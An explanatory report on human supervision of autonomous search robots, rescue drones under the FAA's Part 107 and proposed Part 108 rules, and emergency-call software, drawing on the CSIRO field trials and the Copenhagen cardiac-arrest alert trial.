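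The 12 controlled missions took place over three days at a CSIRO site in Brisbane and lasted half an hour each. The ground included rocks, ramps, stairs and a dark tunnel. Each day the researchers rearranged fences, barriers and barrels to make a new course with 16 objects. Most missions used two tracked robots and one Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. Missions 3 and 4 also used a second Spot.

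Two operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, took part. On each course, each operator first ran a mission with full control of the robots, then one in which they launched the robots but could not direct them afterwards. Robinson and colleagues call this second condition "robot autonomy". In it, the operator still approved reports but could not correct an object's name or position. In both conditions, a safety observer with an emergency stop followed each robot.

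| Measure | Operator could direct the robots | Robots directed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled by all robots | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
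| Safety events | 2 | 3 |

The robots found 94 per cent of the objects with an operator directing them and 84 per cent without one. With an operator, they also covered about 11 per cent more ground and travelled about 14 per cent further. Operators spent 70 per cent of mission time in directed autonomy and 12 per cent in full autonomy. The reported figures for teleoperation conflict (about two minutes per mission in one place and 1.25 per cent of mission time in another), but both are small.

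The difference in safety events is too small to support much of a conclusion. In the missions with an operator, an observer stopped one robot before it could fall from a steep ramp, and another robot fell into a ditch. In the missions without an operator, one robot got caught on equipment, another fell over, and a third pulled on temporary fencing.

### Where the operator made a difference

The results for each pair of missions show that the operator's advantage was uneven.

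| Missions | Course | Found with operator's direction | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 |

The last column adds up to 79, not 81. The total of 81 seems to include two objects from mission 8 that the operator reported after the half hour ended, although Robinson and colleagues state that these did not count.

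Missions 5 and 6 account for seven of the 11 objects by which the two columns differ. An added obstacle had left only a narrow way through part of the second course. In mission 6, a robot got past the obstacle, but the software generated no task to send it further, so much of the area beyond went unexplored. The operator said afterwards that brief teleoperation or a couple of waypoints would have solved the problem. In mission 5, where the operator could intervene, the robots got further.

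This is a good example of what an operator can add, but weak evidence of how often that help is needed. In mission 8, the robots found 14 objects without direction on the same course, twice as many as in mission 6. Without missions 5 and 6, the operator's advantage shrinks to four objects, with 76 found with an operator and 72 without. Three of the six pairs were tied. If the operator made no difference, the other three would still all favour the same side by chance one time in four.

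Missions with tied scores could still differ in speed. The directed robots in mission 1 detected their fifteenth object after 18 and a half minutes, while the undirected robots in mission 2 needed more than 27. But on the third course, the undirected robots in mission 12 detected all 16 objects nearly four minutes sooner than the directed robots in mission 11. Robinson and colleagues conclude that autonomy can match a human-robot team when the ground is easier to cross and the layout more predictable.

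Some of the operator's advantage also came from better reports rather than better searching. In mission 1, an operator used the map to correct the position of at least one object. The rules of the other condition would not have allowed this correction.

### The delay in approving a find

The robots detected their first object sooner when an operator directed them, but the operator then took longer to deal with what they had detected. In mission 1, a robot detected the survivor mannequin after 43 seconds. The operator reviewed the picture about ten minutes later and sent the report after nearly 14 minutes. In mission 2, the robots took more than four minutes to detect the mannequin, but the operator was less busy and reported it before the eighth minute, which would have been better for a real casualty.

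The average delays probably exaggerate the effect. The operators always did the undirected mission second, on a course they had just searched, so they had already seen many of the objects and could approve them more quickly. The team also had not made fast reporting a priority. Still, it is plausible that directing robots leaves less time for checking their pictures. The operators rated the missions they directed as significantly more demanding, mentally and physically, and one said, "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else".

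Requiring approval keeps false alarms from reaching rescuers, but it also delays true finds until someone is free to check them. Robinson and colleagues suggest that operators could control fewer robots or give up other tasks. A rescue service could also have a second person approve finds, which the SubT rules and this experiment did not allow.

### Why the operators intervened

The operators mostly intervened to save time. They sent robots to areas that looked promising, drove them through narrow gaps, or moved them away from nooks that were not worth searching. They also chose robots to suit the terrain, for example by sending a Spot into the tunnel, and sometimes sent a second robot to the same area in case the first failed.

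Some interventions had causes other than the state of the search. One operator attributed some of his to a bad mood after trouble with the robots, and another answered "panic" when asked why he had switched to teleoperation late in a mission. An operator also recalled an earlier cave run in which he and a colleague took over because they didn't trust the autonomy, and rolled the robots over, damaging them.

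After watching the robots work undirected, both operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less. They still found some of the robots' choices hard to understand. One said he couldn't tell that a robot's motor had failed until he checked and saw that the robot hadn't moved. He wanted the system to alert him.

The conditions were easier than in a real search. Both operators knew the test site and were experts on the system, which their own organisation had built. The researchers placed the radio relays in advance because the robots could not choose where to drop them. One operator said he worried less about the robots' safety because observers were watching them. These observers walked with the robots, which nobody could do in a collapsed building. They also held the emergency stop, so they and the operator had separate powers to intervene.

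### Experts, novices and one waypoint

A fire service is unlikely to have operators who have done 100 runs. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested less experienced people on a simulator that used the CSIRO team's software and interface. Their 27 participants were 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics or AI, and five experienced users.

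Each participant watched one tracked robot explore four tunnel maps and could intervene once per map by placing a waypoint. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same run until they intervened. In each run the robot eventually failed, for example by getting stuck in a narrow tunnel. The researchers used ten seconds after the failure as the baseline for a timely intervention. The simulation stopped when the participant placed a waypoint, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered.

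Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediates and experts, often as soon as the robot stalled or came close to a wall. The more experienced groups gave it time to recover. Experts also placed and aimed their waypoints more consistently, pointing the robot away from trouble. On the first map, novices and intermediates tended to send it into the narrow tunnel where it would get stuck.

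The robot covered significantly more ground after an expert or intermediate had intervened than it did alone, but not after a novice had. Novices still rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while intermediates rated theirs at 4.2. Eight of the 27 participants did not provide usable ratings.

On the third map, the robot did better alone than with human help. It worked well until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Most participants intervened but did not correct this mistake.

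The study can't show whether experts did better because they waited, because they chose better waypoints, or both. The analysis also appears to treat the 108 interventions as if they came from 108 people instead of 27, which would make differences between groups seem more reliable than they are. With only five experts, one unusual person could have changed the result.

Most participants, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. Waiting for a request might stop novices from intervening too soon, but it works only if the software can recognise the problem. The robot on the third map was driving without difficulty, so nothing obvious would have triggered a request.

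### Field comparisons since 2022

In SubT, the operator had to approve every report, but DARPA's next rescue competition, the Triage Challenge, did not let operators approve any. Drones and ground robots had to find casualties and assess their injuries. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) forbade team members to mark regions of interest in the pictures or to confirm or reject the system's assessment of a casualty. A person could still steer the robots, but teams needed at least 60 per cent autonomous operation to qualify for the rounds with medics, and they earned a bonus for maintaining that share in those rounds.

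Medics received the software's assessments and decided whom to treat, so a person still checked its work, but only on reaching the casualty. This removes the delay at the operator's desk but could leave a serious mistake undiscovered for longer, because a casualty wrongly rated as stable may be the last one a medic visits.

The University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, won the final in Texas in November 2026. The team's drones and robot dogs put colour-coded pins on the medics' tablets to show where casualties were and who needed help first (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…*). According to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, medics working with RoboScout found all the casualties, while medics without robots found about half.

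That is a large difference, but it measures the value of adding robots to a team of people, not of adding an operator's direction to a team of robots, as the Brisbane missions did. Under the competition rules, drones also went in before the medics, so this head start may explain part of the gain. Tucker (2026), in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, describes an earlier RoboScout exercise in which the robots searched for ten minutes before two medics entered.

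RoboScout's operators steered manually for almost 40 per cent of each run in the final, according to UA.News, although the systems could work autonomously. This was close to the maximum the 60 per cent threshold allowed, and far more than the CSIRO operators had used in Brisbane. The tasks and counting methods differ too much to show which system was more autonomous, but the 2026 winners evidently still found manual control useful.

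In a real emergency, the more autonomous modes may not be available. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes a German chemical plant where, in November 2024, explosive gas had collected in a fire-damaged reactor. A robot had to open a valve so that the plant could introduce an inert gas. The researchers had a module for the robot with extra sensors and software to assist the operators, but it needed Wi-Fi, which they could not set up in time across the 200-metre safety distance. The module also could not withstand the corrosive air. They removed it and teleoperated the robot throughout.

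The robot reached the valve in about ten minutes and opened it. Lichtenfeld and colleagues think waypoints would have been particularly useful, because the team already knew where the reactor was. A member of the plant's crisis team watched the robot's pictures with the operators, confirmed that they had reached the right reactor and helped them decide which valve to open.

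## Drones sent to emergency calls and the pilot's changing role

A drone-as-first-responder programme sends a drone to an emergency call along with human responders. The drone usually arrives first and shows them what to expect. Police in Chula Vista, California, began the first American programme in 2018, and other police and fire services have since started their own. Many of these drones can fly to an address by themselves, but American aviation law still makes one pilot responsible for each flight and requires that pilot to be able to direct it.

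In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, proposed a different arrangement for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. A company or agency would be responsible for the flight, and an employee called a flight coordinator would supervise it, possibly along with several other flights. One of the main disputes about the proposal is whether a flight coordinator could take direct control of a drone, as the operators in the Brisbane trials could with any of their robots.

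### One call from dispatch to landing

Suppose a caller reports that a man has fallen into a flooded river two kilometres from a fire station with a drone on its roof. Programmes differ, but a typical flight from an automatic dock would go roughly like this.

| Stage | What the aircraft and its software do | What the pilot may do |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | Display the call and its location | Decide whether to send the drone |
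| Launch | Check battery, positioning and wind, then take off | Start the launch or cancel it |
| Flight to the scene | Follow a route at a preset height | Pause, redirect, steer by hand or turn back |
| At the scene | Hold position and steady the camera | Steer, aim the camera, zoom |
| Return | Fly home on command, or when the battery is low | Order the return, or choose another landing place |
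| Landing | Line up with the dock and descend | Abort the landing |

The pilot starts the mission by accepting the call. An agency could instead let the dispatch software launch the drone for certain kinds of call unless the pilot objects within a few seconds, which would be level 6 on the 1978 scale. This would save little time, because the flight takes about two and a quarter minutes at 15 metres per second, and a pilot who needs ten seconds to read the call adds less than a tenth to that. If the software sends the only drone to a false alarm, the next caller has to wait for it to come back.

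On the way, the software steers while the pilot watches the map and the camera. The pilot's workload rises sharply at the river. The man is no longer where the caller saw him, so the pilot takes manual control (human-initiative switching) and follows the bank downstream, flying lower wherever branches hide the water.

The incident commander may be watching the same pictures on a tablet and can ask for a closer look at the far bank, but cannot fly the drone. If a rescue helicopter is coming, the commander can tell the pilot to clear the area, and the pilot decides how. In Chula Vista's early flights, two people shared authority over the drone. A pilot on the roof launched it and watched the sky around it, while an officer at a desk flew it to the call.

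Near the end of the flight, the drone's software may override the pilot's commands. Designers usually program the drone to return home at a set battery charge, and many models will land wherever they are if the charge falls much further. A pilot who has just found the person they were looking for may be able to delay the return, but only up to a limit set by the manufacturer. The manufacturer or the agency also decides beforehand what the drone does if it loses its radio link.

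### The remote pilot under Part 107

Most small civilian drones in the United States fly under Part 107, a set of FAA rules in force since 2016. Each flight has a remote pilot in command, who holds an FAA certificate and is the final authority on how the aircraft flies. Software may steer the aircraft, but the pilot must be able to direct it well enough to keep it within the rules. In an in-flight emergency, the pilot may break those rules as far as the emergency requires.

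The pilot can also refuse to fly the drone dangerously, even if the incident commander asks. For example, the pilot can refuse to fly under a bridge if they think the drone will hit a cable. The commander still runs the rescue and can order the drone to leave.

Without a waiver, Part 107 requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight and forbids one person to fly more than one drone at a time. The waiver for flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) makes a drone-as-first-responder programme practical, because few emergencies happen within view of the station. It usually adds conditions, such as a height limit or a way to detect other aircraft, but leaves the remote pilot in command. A public agency can also get a certificate of waiver or authorization to fly its drones as government aircraft.

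Applicants for a remote pilot certificate under Part 107 take a written test on subjects such as weather and airspace, but no flying test. A police service that wants pilots who can follow a swimmer under trees therefore has to train and test them itself.

### The operations supervisor and the flight coordinator

The proposed rules, known as Part 108, are intended to make drone operations "safe, routine, and scalable" (FAA, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, Federal Register, 2025). They would replace individual waivers with general permission for several kinds of work, including deliveries, surveys and "civic interest" flights. They would cover aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) at heights up to 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, 2025). The FAA had not issued the final rules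 as of 3 December 2026, so these provisions could change.

Part 108 would divide the remote pilot's job between two people. According to Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, the operations supervisor would have final authority over the safe operation of all the organisation's drones but would not handle them directly, while the flight coordinator would have "tactical oversight" of the aircraft in the air. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) describes the change as moving responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation.

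| | Part 107 with a waiver | Part 108 as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Final authority over the flight | Remote pilot in command | Operations supervisor |
| Person who directs the aircraft | Certificated remote pilot, or someone that pilot supervises | Flight coordinator authorised by the organisation |
| Proof of competence | Written FAA test | Training and at least five hours on the same make and model |
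| Usual form of control | Manual or automated | Simple commands to automated systems |
| Aircraft per person | One, unless the FAA waives the limit | As many as the person can safely manage |

Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, quotes the FAA's explanation that certification does not fit the aircraft and operations it has in mind. But Part 108 would require more practical experience than Part 107 does. As Pilot Institute describes the proposal, coordinators would gain their five hours under supervision and need five hours in every 12 months to stay current. Whether that is enough depends on how they spend the time, since five hours of watching a drone fly to map points would prepare them poorly for a search along a river.

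The loss of final authority could matter more than the loss of the certificate. Suppose the coordinator at the river thinks the wind is too strong for the drone to go lower, but the supervisor tells them to continue. Under Part 107, the pilot can refuse, and that decision is final. If the supervisor had final authority, the coordinator would have weaker grounds to refuse, even though the supervisor may not be watching a screen and may be responsible for flights across a whole county. But a supervisor could also ground every drone as soon as one developed a fault, which no single pilot can do.

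The incident commander's authority over the drones also matters. Nilsson reports that only people whom the organisation has qualified and authorised could direct its flights. If a city hires a contractor to run its drones, the operations supervisor works for the contractor and the commander works for the fire service. Pilot Institute notes that civic-interest operators would have to coordinate emergency flights with local police or government agencies. The contractor and the fire service would need to agree beforehand on who can recall the drones, because arguing about it while a helicopter approaches would waste time.

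### Commands in place of a joystick

The FAA calls the new style of control Simplified User Interaction. The aircraft would keep itself stable in bad weather or after an equipment failure, so the coordinator would not need the skills to stabilize it. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of controlling the aircraft directly. These commands would presumably include "search this bank", "hold" and "return". The arrangement resembles directed autonomy, but without the option of flying by joystick.

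A coordinator limited to such commands could probably still stop the drone or redirect it, but might lose the ability to correct a movement while the drone is making it. If the software flies the drone towards a cable that its sensors have missed, "hold" will prevent the collision if the command arrives in time. But if the drone is drifting into the cable because its positioning system has failed, "hold" may not help, because the software already registers the drone as stationary. A pilot with a camera and a joystick could see the drift and steer away from the cable.

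The software would also make some moves without waiting for the coordinator. According to Pilot Institute, drones under Part 108 would detect and avoid other aircraft automatically. There is a good case for this, because a coordinator who had to approve each manoeuvre could easily be too late. Automatic avoidance is level 7 or higher on the 1978 scale, even if the coordinator chooses every destination.

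Before the flight, the manufacturer would publish the conditions in which each model may operate, and the FAA would approve the area. For flights near groups of 25 people or more, the operator would also have to use an approved method of "strategic deconfliction". Each operator describes its planned flight as blocks of airspace with start and end times, and these plans are compared so that flights don't overlap.

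A delivery is easy to describe this way because its destination is known. In the river search, the coordinator doesn't know how far the man has drifted, so the drone could reach the edge of its planned airspace while he is still in view. Planners could reserve a longer stretch of river or let the coordinator add airspace during the flight. The proposal does allow some exceptions, since Pilot Institute says operators would have ten days to report emergency deviations. Even so, a coordinator can deviate only if the software accepts the command.

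### Whether a rescue flight needs direct control

Industry groups and many operators told the FAA that the proposal would in effect rule out traditional control by a pilot. According to DLA Piper, they argued that this would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots. DroneUp, a drone company, opposes removing the remote pilot from the rules and calls the coordinator's title ambiguous. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association reports that a coalition of pilots' groups wants the FAA to certify key staff.

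The objection about control is stronger for rescues than for deliveries. A delivery company can survey its routes, choose clear landing spots and cancel in bad weather. Rescuers have to go where the casualty is, often in places nobody has mapped for drones, and the aim of the flight can change from finding a man to guiding a boat past a fallen tree. A designer can't provide a command for every such task, but a skilled pilot with direct control can improvise the movements it needs.

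The FAA's general answer, in a passage of its proposal quoted by Pilot Institute, is that the pilot's role has declined as drones have become more autonomous and will keep declining. On this view, a rule built around a skilled pilot would preserve a job that is no longer needed. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, supports the new roles and describes the existing waivers and exemptions as a patchwork that limited the growth of drone services. More growth could mean more rescue drones, including in places with no trained pilot on duty overnight.

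The two sides are partly talking about different stages of the call. Automated flight to the scene is already common, and there is little reason for a pilot to steer two kilometres in a straight line. The case for direct control concerns the last hundred metres, and the general decline in the pilot's role doesn't show that commands are good enough there. Skilled pilots flying by hand might find more people, or they might hit more branches, and settling the question would require comparing the same searches flown by hand and by command.

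In *Part 108*, Drone U, another training company, accepts approval of the organisation instead of a certificate for each pilot, but asks the FAA to let pilots or supervisors keep manual override in degraded conditions. This compromise seems reasonable but has two difficulties. Pilots who fly by hand only when something has gone wrong will be out of practice, which is one of Bainbridge's ironies of automation. Manual control also needs a quick, reliable radio link, and the link is often poor in degraded conditions. For the override to work, an agency would have to make its coordinators practise it, preferably on ordinary calls in good weather.

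The FAA has to answer significant objections when it issues the final rule. In January 2026 it asked for more comments, but only on right of way and on how aircraft make themselves visible electronically. Its notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), reports that more than half of about 3,100 earlier comments discussed right of way. The agency said it would treat new comments on anything else as out of scope, so the only comments it will consider in the dispute about manual control are those submitted by October 2025.

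Drones would have to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. Many crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to give way to drones, except in certain busy airspace, over the densest crowds, and when taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. Pilot Institute notes that some police and other public aircraft may lawfully fly without broadcasting. A police helicopter crew flying without broadcasting might therefore be legally required to avoid a drone that is searching the same river and is hard to see. An incident commander can keep the two apart if told that both are there.

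### Neglect time and fan-out

Part 108 would also make it easier for one person to supervise several drones. How many a person can handle depends partly on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably with nobody attending to it. The other quantity is interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to get it working acceptably again. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, of Brigham Young University, combined the two in an estimate called fan-out:

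fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a drone flies acceptably for 45 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. Its cycle lasts a minute and takes up a quarter of the person's time, so four such drones would keep the person fully occupied:

(45 + 15) / 15 = 4

This is an upper limit rather than a comfortable workload, because it assumes that the drones never need attention at the same time and that the person switches between them without losing time. If the person needs five seconds to work out what each drone is doing, the interaction time rises to 20 seconds and the fan-out falls to (45 + 20) / 20 = 3.25, or three drones in practice.

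Drones don't take turns, either. If each of the four needs attention a quarter of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two need it at any given moment is

1 − 0.75⁴ − 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.26

So at least one drone would be waiting about a quarter of the time, even if nothing unusual happened. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell later added waiting time to the fan-out estimate for this reason.

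The estimate also changes during a call. A drone on its way to the scene might fly unattended for 110 seconds between ten-second checks, which gives a fan-out of 120 / 10 = 12. At the scene, the same drone might fly unattended for only 20 seconds before needing 40 seconds of searching and camera work. That gives a fan-out of 60 / 40 = 1.5, which rounds down to one drone per pilot.

A coordinator might have one drone at a scene and two on their way to other calls. If the drone at the scene needs 40 seconds of attention per minute and the others need five seconds each, the coordinator is busy for 50 seconds of every minute. If a flood then puts all three drones at scenes at once, they need 120 seconds of attention per minute, enough to occupy two people full time, even though there are no more drones than before and each one works just as well.

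Emergencies often happen at the same time. A storm floods several streets, an earthquake damages many buildings, and a failed radio mast affects every drone using it. An estimate based on average demand is therefore least reliable on the days when a rescue service most needs it. If all three drones need attention at once, the last one waits 80 seconds. It can hover safely for that long, but a man carried along at two metres per second will have moved 160 metres and may be out of the camera's view.

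Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable work. If a drone only has to avoid crashing and can hover for 20 minutes on its battery, its neglect time is 1,200 seconds. With the same 40 seconds of interaction, its fan-out is 1,240 / 40 = 31. When the same drone and pilot had to keep a moving person in view, the fan-out was 1.5. When a manufacturer advertises that one person can supervise 30 of its drones, the buyer should treat the figure as the manufacturer's own claim and ask what the drones were doing.

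Manual control reduces fan-out to one, because the pilot has to attend to the drone continuously. This creates a conflict between two aims of drone programmes, letting coordinators steer by hand and giving each of them several drones. An agency can allow both, but while a coordinator steers one drone, somebody else has to take over the others or they have to wait somewhere safe.

### Limits on aircraft per person

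Part 108 would not set a maximum number of drones for each coordinator. As Nilsson summarises it, the proposal says that a coordinator must not have more aircraft than can be safely managed in normal and emergency conditions. Including emergencies is useful because it rules out staffing plans based only on quiet periods. But it is unclear whether "emergency" means a problem with a drone, such as a failed motor, or one on the ground, such as a citywide flood, during which every drone may be working normally.

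The manufacturer would have to publish a ratio of aircraft to coordinators in its operating instructions, according to Pilot Institute. Manufacturers know their software well, but they also sell more drones if one person can supervise more of them. A ratio worked out for parcel deliveries would be of little use for searches. An emergency service could treat the published ratio as an upper limit and set a lower ratio for drones at a scene.

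A civic-interest permit would allow its holder a fleet of up to 25 aircraft, but this does not mean that one coordinator could supervise all of them. Pilot Institute also lists working-time limits of 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. To staff one desk for all 168 hours of the week, an agency would need at least four coordinators (168 / 50 = 3.36), before allowing for holidays or illness. If a flood required two people at the controls, the agency would have to call in someone off duty, who might be unable to come because the proposal requires ten hours of rest in every 24.

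Drone light shows, for which the FAA has waived the limit of one drone per person, are the clearest existing examples of one pilot flying many aircraft. A single pilot may launch hundreds of small drones on paths that the designers programmed beforehand. The pilot can stop the show but can't usefully steer each drone, so nearly all the control happens during preparation.

An accident in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024 showed how much depends on that preparation. Drones collided and fell during a holiday show, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. Federal investigators' preliminary findings pointed to mistakes in the set-up: the show's position was several degrees out of line, and some drones had not received the complete flight instructions. The pilot's right to intervene gave little protection once the drones were colliding. The accident suggests that as the number of aircraft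 grows, safety depends more on checks before take-off and less on the pilot intervening in flight. It doesn't show that one person can't safely supervise three rescue drones, which fly far apart and on separate tasks.

An agency could use this to protect its coordinators by allowing each of them only one drone at a scene at a time, with any others on their way, returning or in the dock. The dispatch system would delay another launch until a second coordinator was free. Some callers would wait longer for a drone, but every drone over a casualty would have somebody watching its pictures.

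### What would happen to existing programmes

The proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flight beyond visual line of sight. Day, who writes about public safety for the trade site Autonomy Global, objects that drone-as-first-responder programmes depend on these waivers and that the replacement would cost agencies more. Nilsson expects existing waivers to remain valid until a transition period ends, but DLA Piper reports complaints that the proposal gives waiver holders no clear way to move to the new system.

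Under the replacement, a civic-interest permit would require a government contract, last 24 months and have to be requested at least 120 days ahead, so a service would have to apply before a disaster began. Permit holders could fly over denser areas in an emergency than at other times. Regular flights within half a mile of 100 or more people would need an operating certificate, which requires a formal safety management system and brings more FAA oversight. A city police service would probably need the certificate, but a volunteer mountain rescue team might never need it. Commenters cited by DLA Piper said these requirements suit large companies better than small operators and public-safety agencies.

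Agencies would have other ways to keep a pilot at the controls. Civic-interest permits are not meant to replace the certificates of waiver or authorization that public agencies already use, according to Pilot Institute. In April 2026, the FAA also announced how it would use a newer power to waive almost any of its rules. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* reports that one ground for such a waiver is infrequent work of high value to society, such as disaster relief, first response, and search and rescue. This ground fits a team that flies after floods but not a police drone that answers 20 calls a day, although the police agency might qualify on another ground.

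Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to issue the final rule, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the draft since 10 July. The FAA had published the proposal almost a year late. Until the final rule takes effect, the remote pilot in command keeps final authority over each flight under Part 107, and an agency that wants one pilot to fly several drones still needs a waiver.

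## Software that listens to emergency calls

Before a drone or an ambulance leaves for an emergency, someone has to find out from the caller what happened. Software can now help with that conversation, and in some American centres it handles the simplest calls alone. The operator here is the call-taker, who questions the caller, or the dispatcher, who assigns crews. In many centres one person does both jobs.

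### One call in four stages

Suppose a man collapses in cardiac arrest and starts gasping, as often happens. The gasps sound like snoring, so when his wife calls for help, she says that he is breathing. The four-stage model of automation divides what software could do with her call into four stages.

| Stage | What the software does | What the call-taker can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Transcribes the call | Can ignore the text and rely on the caller's voice |
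| Analysing it | Flags a possible cardiac arrest | Can dismiss the alert or ask more questions first |
| Deciding | Recommends a priority | Can choose a different one |
| Acting | Sends a crew | Depends on the design: can withhold approval, veto the dispatch, or only recall the crew |

The 911 centre in Norfolk, Virginia, transcribes emergency calls live so that call-takers and supervisors can follow them, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). A transcript can mislead anyone who didn't hear the call, even though it gives no orders. *AI Special Project Final Report* (Gizikis and Lonergan, 2024) describes tests that emergency centres ran with the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). In about 70 Czech test calls, the software sometimes put the conversation in the wrong order or added sentences that nobody had spoken, especially when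 people talked fast. It also missed Czech questions, which speakers mark only by intonation. If the call-taker asked "He's breathing?", the transcript could therefore show the question as a statement that he was breathing.

Such errors can also affect other software that uses the transcript. For example, Copenhagen's ambulance service tested a cardiac arrest detection program that turned speech into text and then classified the text, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* explains. A call-taker who ignores a poor transcript may still receive an alert based on it, or receive no alert when one is needed.

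Some programs check the call-taker's questions instead of the diagnosis. In Snohomish County, Washington, one called Cora listens silently to 911 calls and ticks off the information the call-taker has collected (FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*). The call-taker can still ask again about a ticked item, such as breathing. In a German test, 184 people tried software that suggested questions during 1,319 simulated cases. They rated its hints 4.3 out of 5, which shows that they liked the hints but not whether the hints were correct. Gizikis and Lonergan report that the control centre in Ludwigshafen found the software unready for use and in need of much more medical knowledge.

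Automatic dispatch already exists in a limited form. Fredman and Byrsell (2025), in *From manual routines to life-saving automation*, report that Sweden's emergency call service, SOS Alarm, automated a step that took 20 to 30 seconds by hand and now takes less than two. In a 2024 pilot in three regions, its system also automatically alerted volunteers trained in resuscitation. SOS Alarm's *112 after your call* tells the public that an ambulance leaves once the operator has determined what help is needed, so the automation seems to carry out a person's decision faster. However, the operator loses up to half a minute in which to correct a mistake, and so needs a quick way to recall the crew.

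### The Copenhagen trial

Few researchers have tested whether such software changes what dispatchers do. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies of medical call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026, only two of them randomised trials. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) describe the earlier trial in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. It ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019, well before the current generation of language models.

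Copenhagen's dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in handling emergency calls. Every second during a call, the software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the probability passed a preset threshold, a computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, while in the other the software recorded the alert but hid it.

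Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but those who followed it had instructions to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. The alert was therefore only a suggestion, roughly level 4 on the 1978 scale.

The service received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the software processed only 169,049 of them because its servers were too small and sometimes failed. It flagged 5,847 calls, and the trial randomised 5,242 of these. Most turned out to be false alarms. The researchers removed these, along with cases such as repeat calls and calls where someone had already started resuscitation (CPR), which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests to compare.

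| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 min | 1.7 min |
| Calls in which the dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers recognised an arrest an average of 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared. The counts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −1.6 to +6.8 percentage points for the difference in recognition rates, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful gain.

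Across all the calls it processed, the software itself detected 85.0 per cent of the 1,110 cardiac arrests (its sensitivity), compared with 77.5 per cent for the dispatchers. But it correctly ruled out an arrest in only 97.4 per cent of the other calls (its specificity), compared with 99.6 per cent for the dispatchers. Because nearly all calls are about something else, this small difference led to many more false alarms. Only 17.8 per cent of the software's alerts were right, while 55.8 per cent of the arrests that dispatchers suspected were real.

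### Why the alerts changed so little

Part of the reason is that the trial included only arrests that the software had flagged. These seem to have been easier to recognise than average, since dispatchers recognised 90.5 per cent of them without seeing an alert. The alerts could therefore raise recognition by 9.5 points at most. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 per cent, which was practically impossible, and they ended with 654 calls instead of the 712 they wanted.

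Advice can improve a decision only if the dispatcher would otherwise have got it wrong and changes course because of the advice:

gain = share missed without advice × share of those misses that the advice corrects

If the alerts had corrected a quarter of the misses, the gain would have been 9.5 × 0.25, or about 2.4 points. This is close to the trial's observed gain of 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

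Dispatchers also had good reasons not to act on an alert alone. More than four in five alerts were false, and the software explained none of them. A dispatcher would naturally respond by asking about the patient's breathing, which they would probably do anyway. If the caller then repeats that her husband is breathing, the dispatcher has to choose between believing a witness and believing an unexplained alert that is usually wrong. In 22 calls, dispatchers failed to recognise a cardiac arrest although a correct alert was on the screen.

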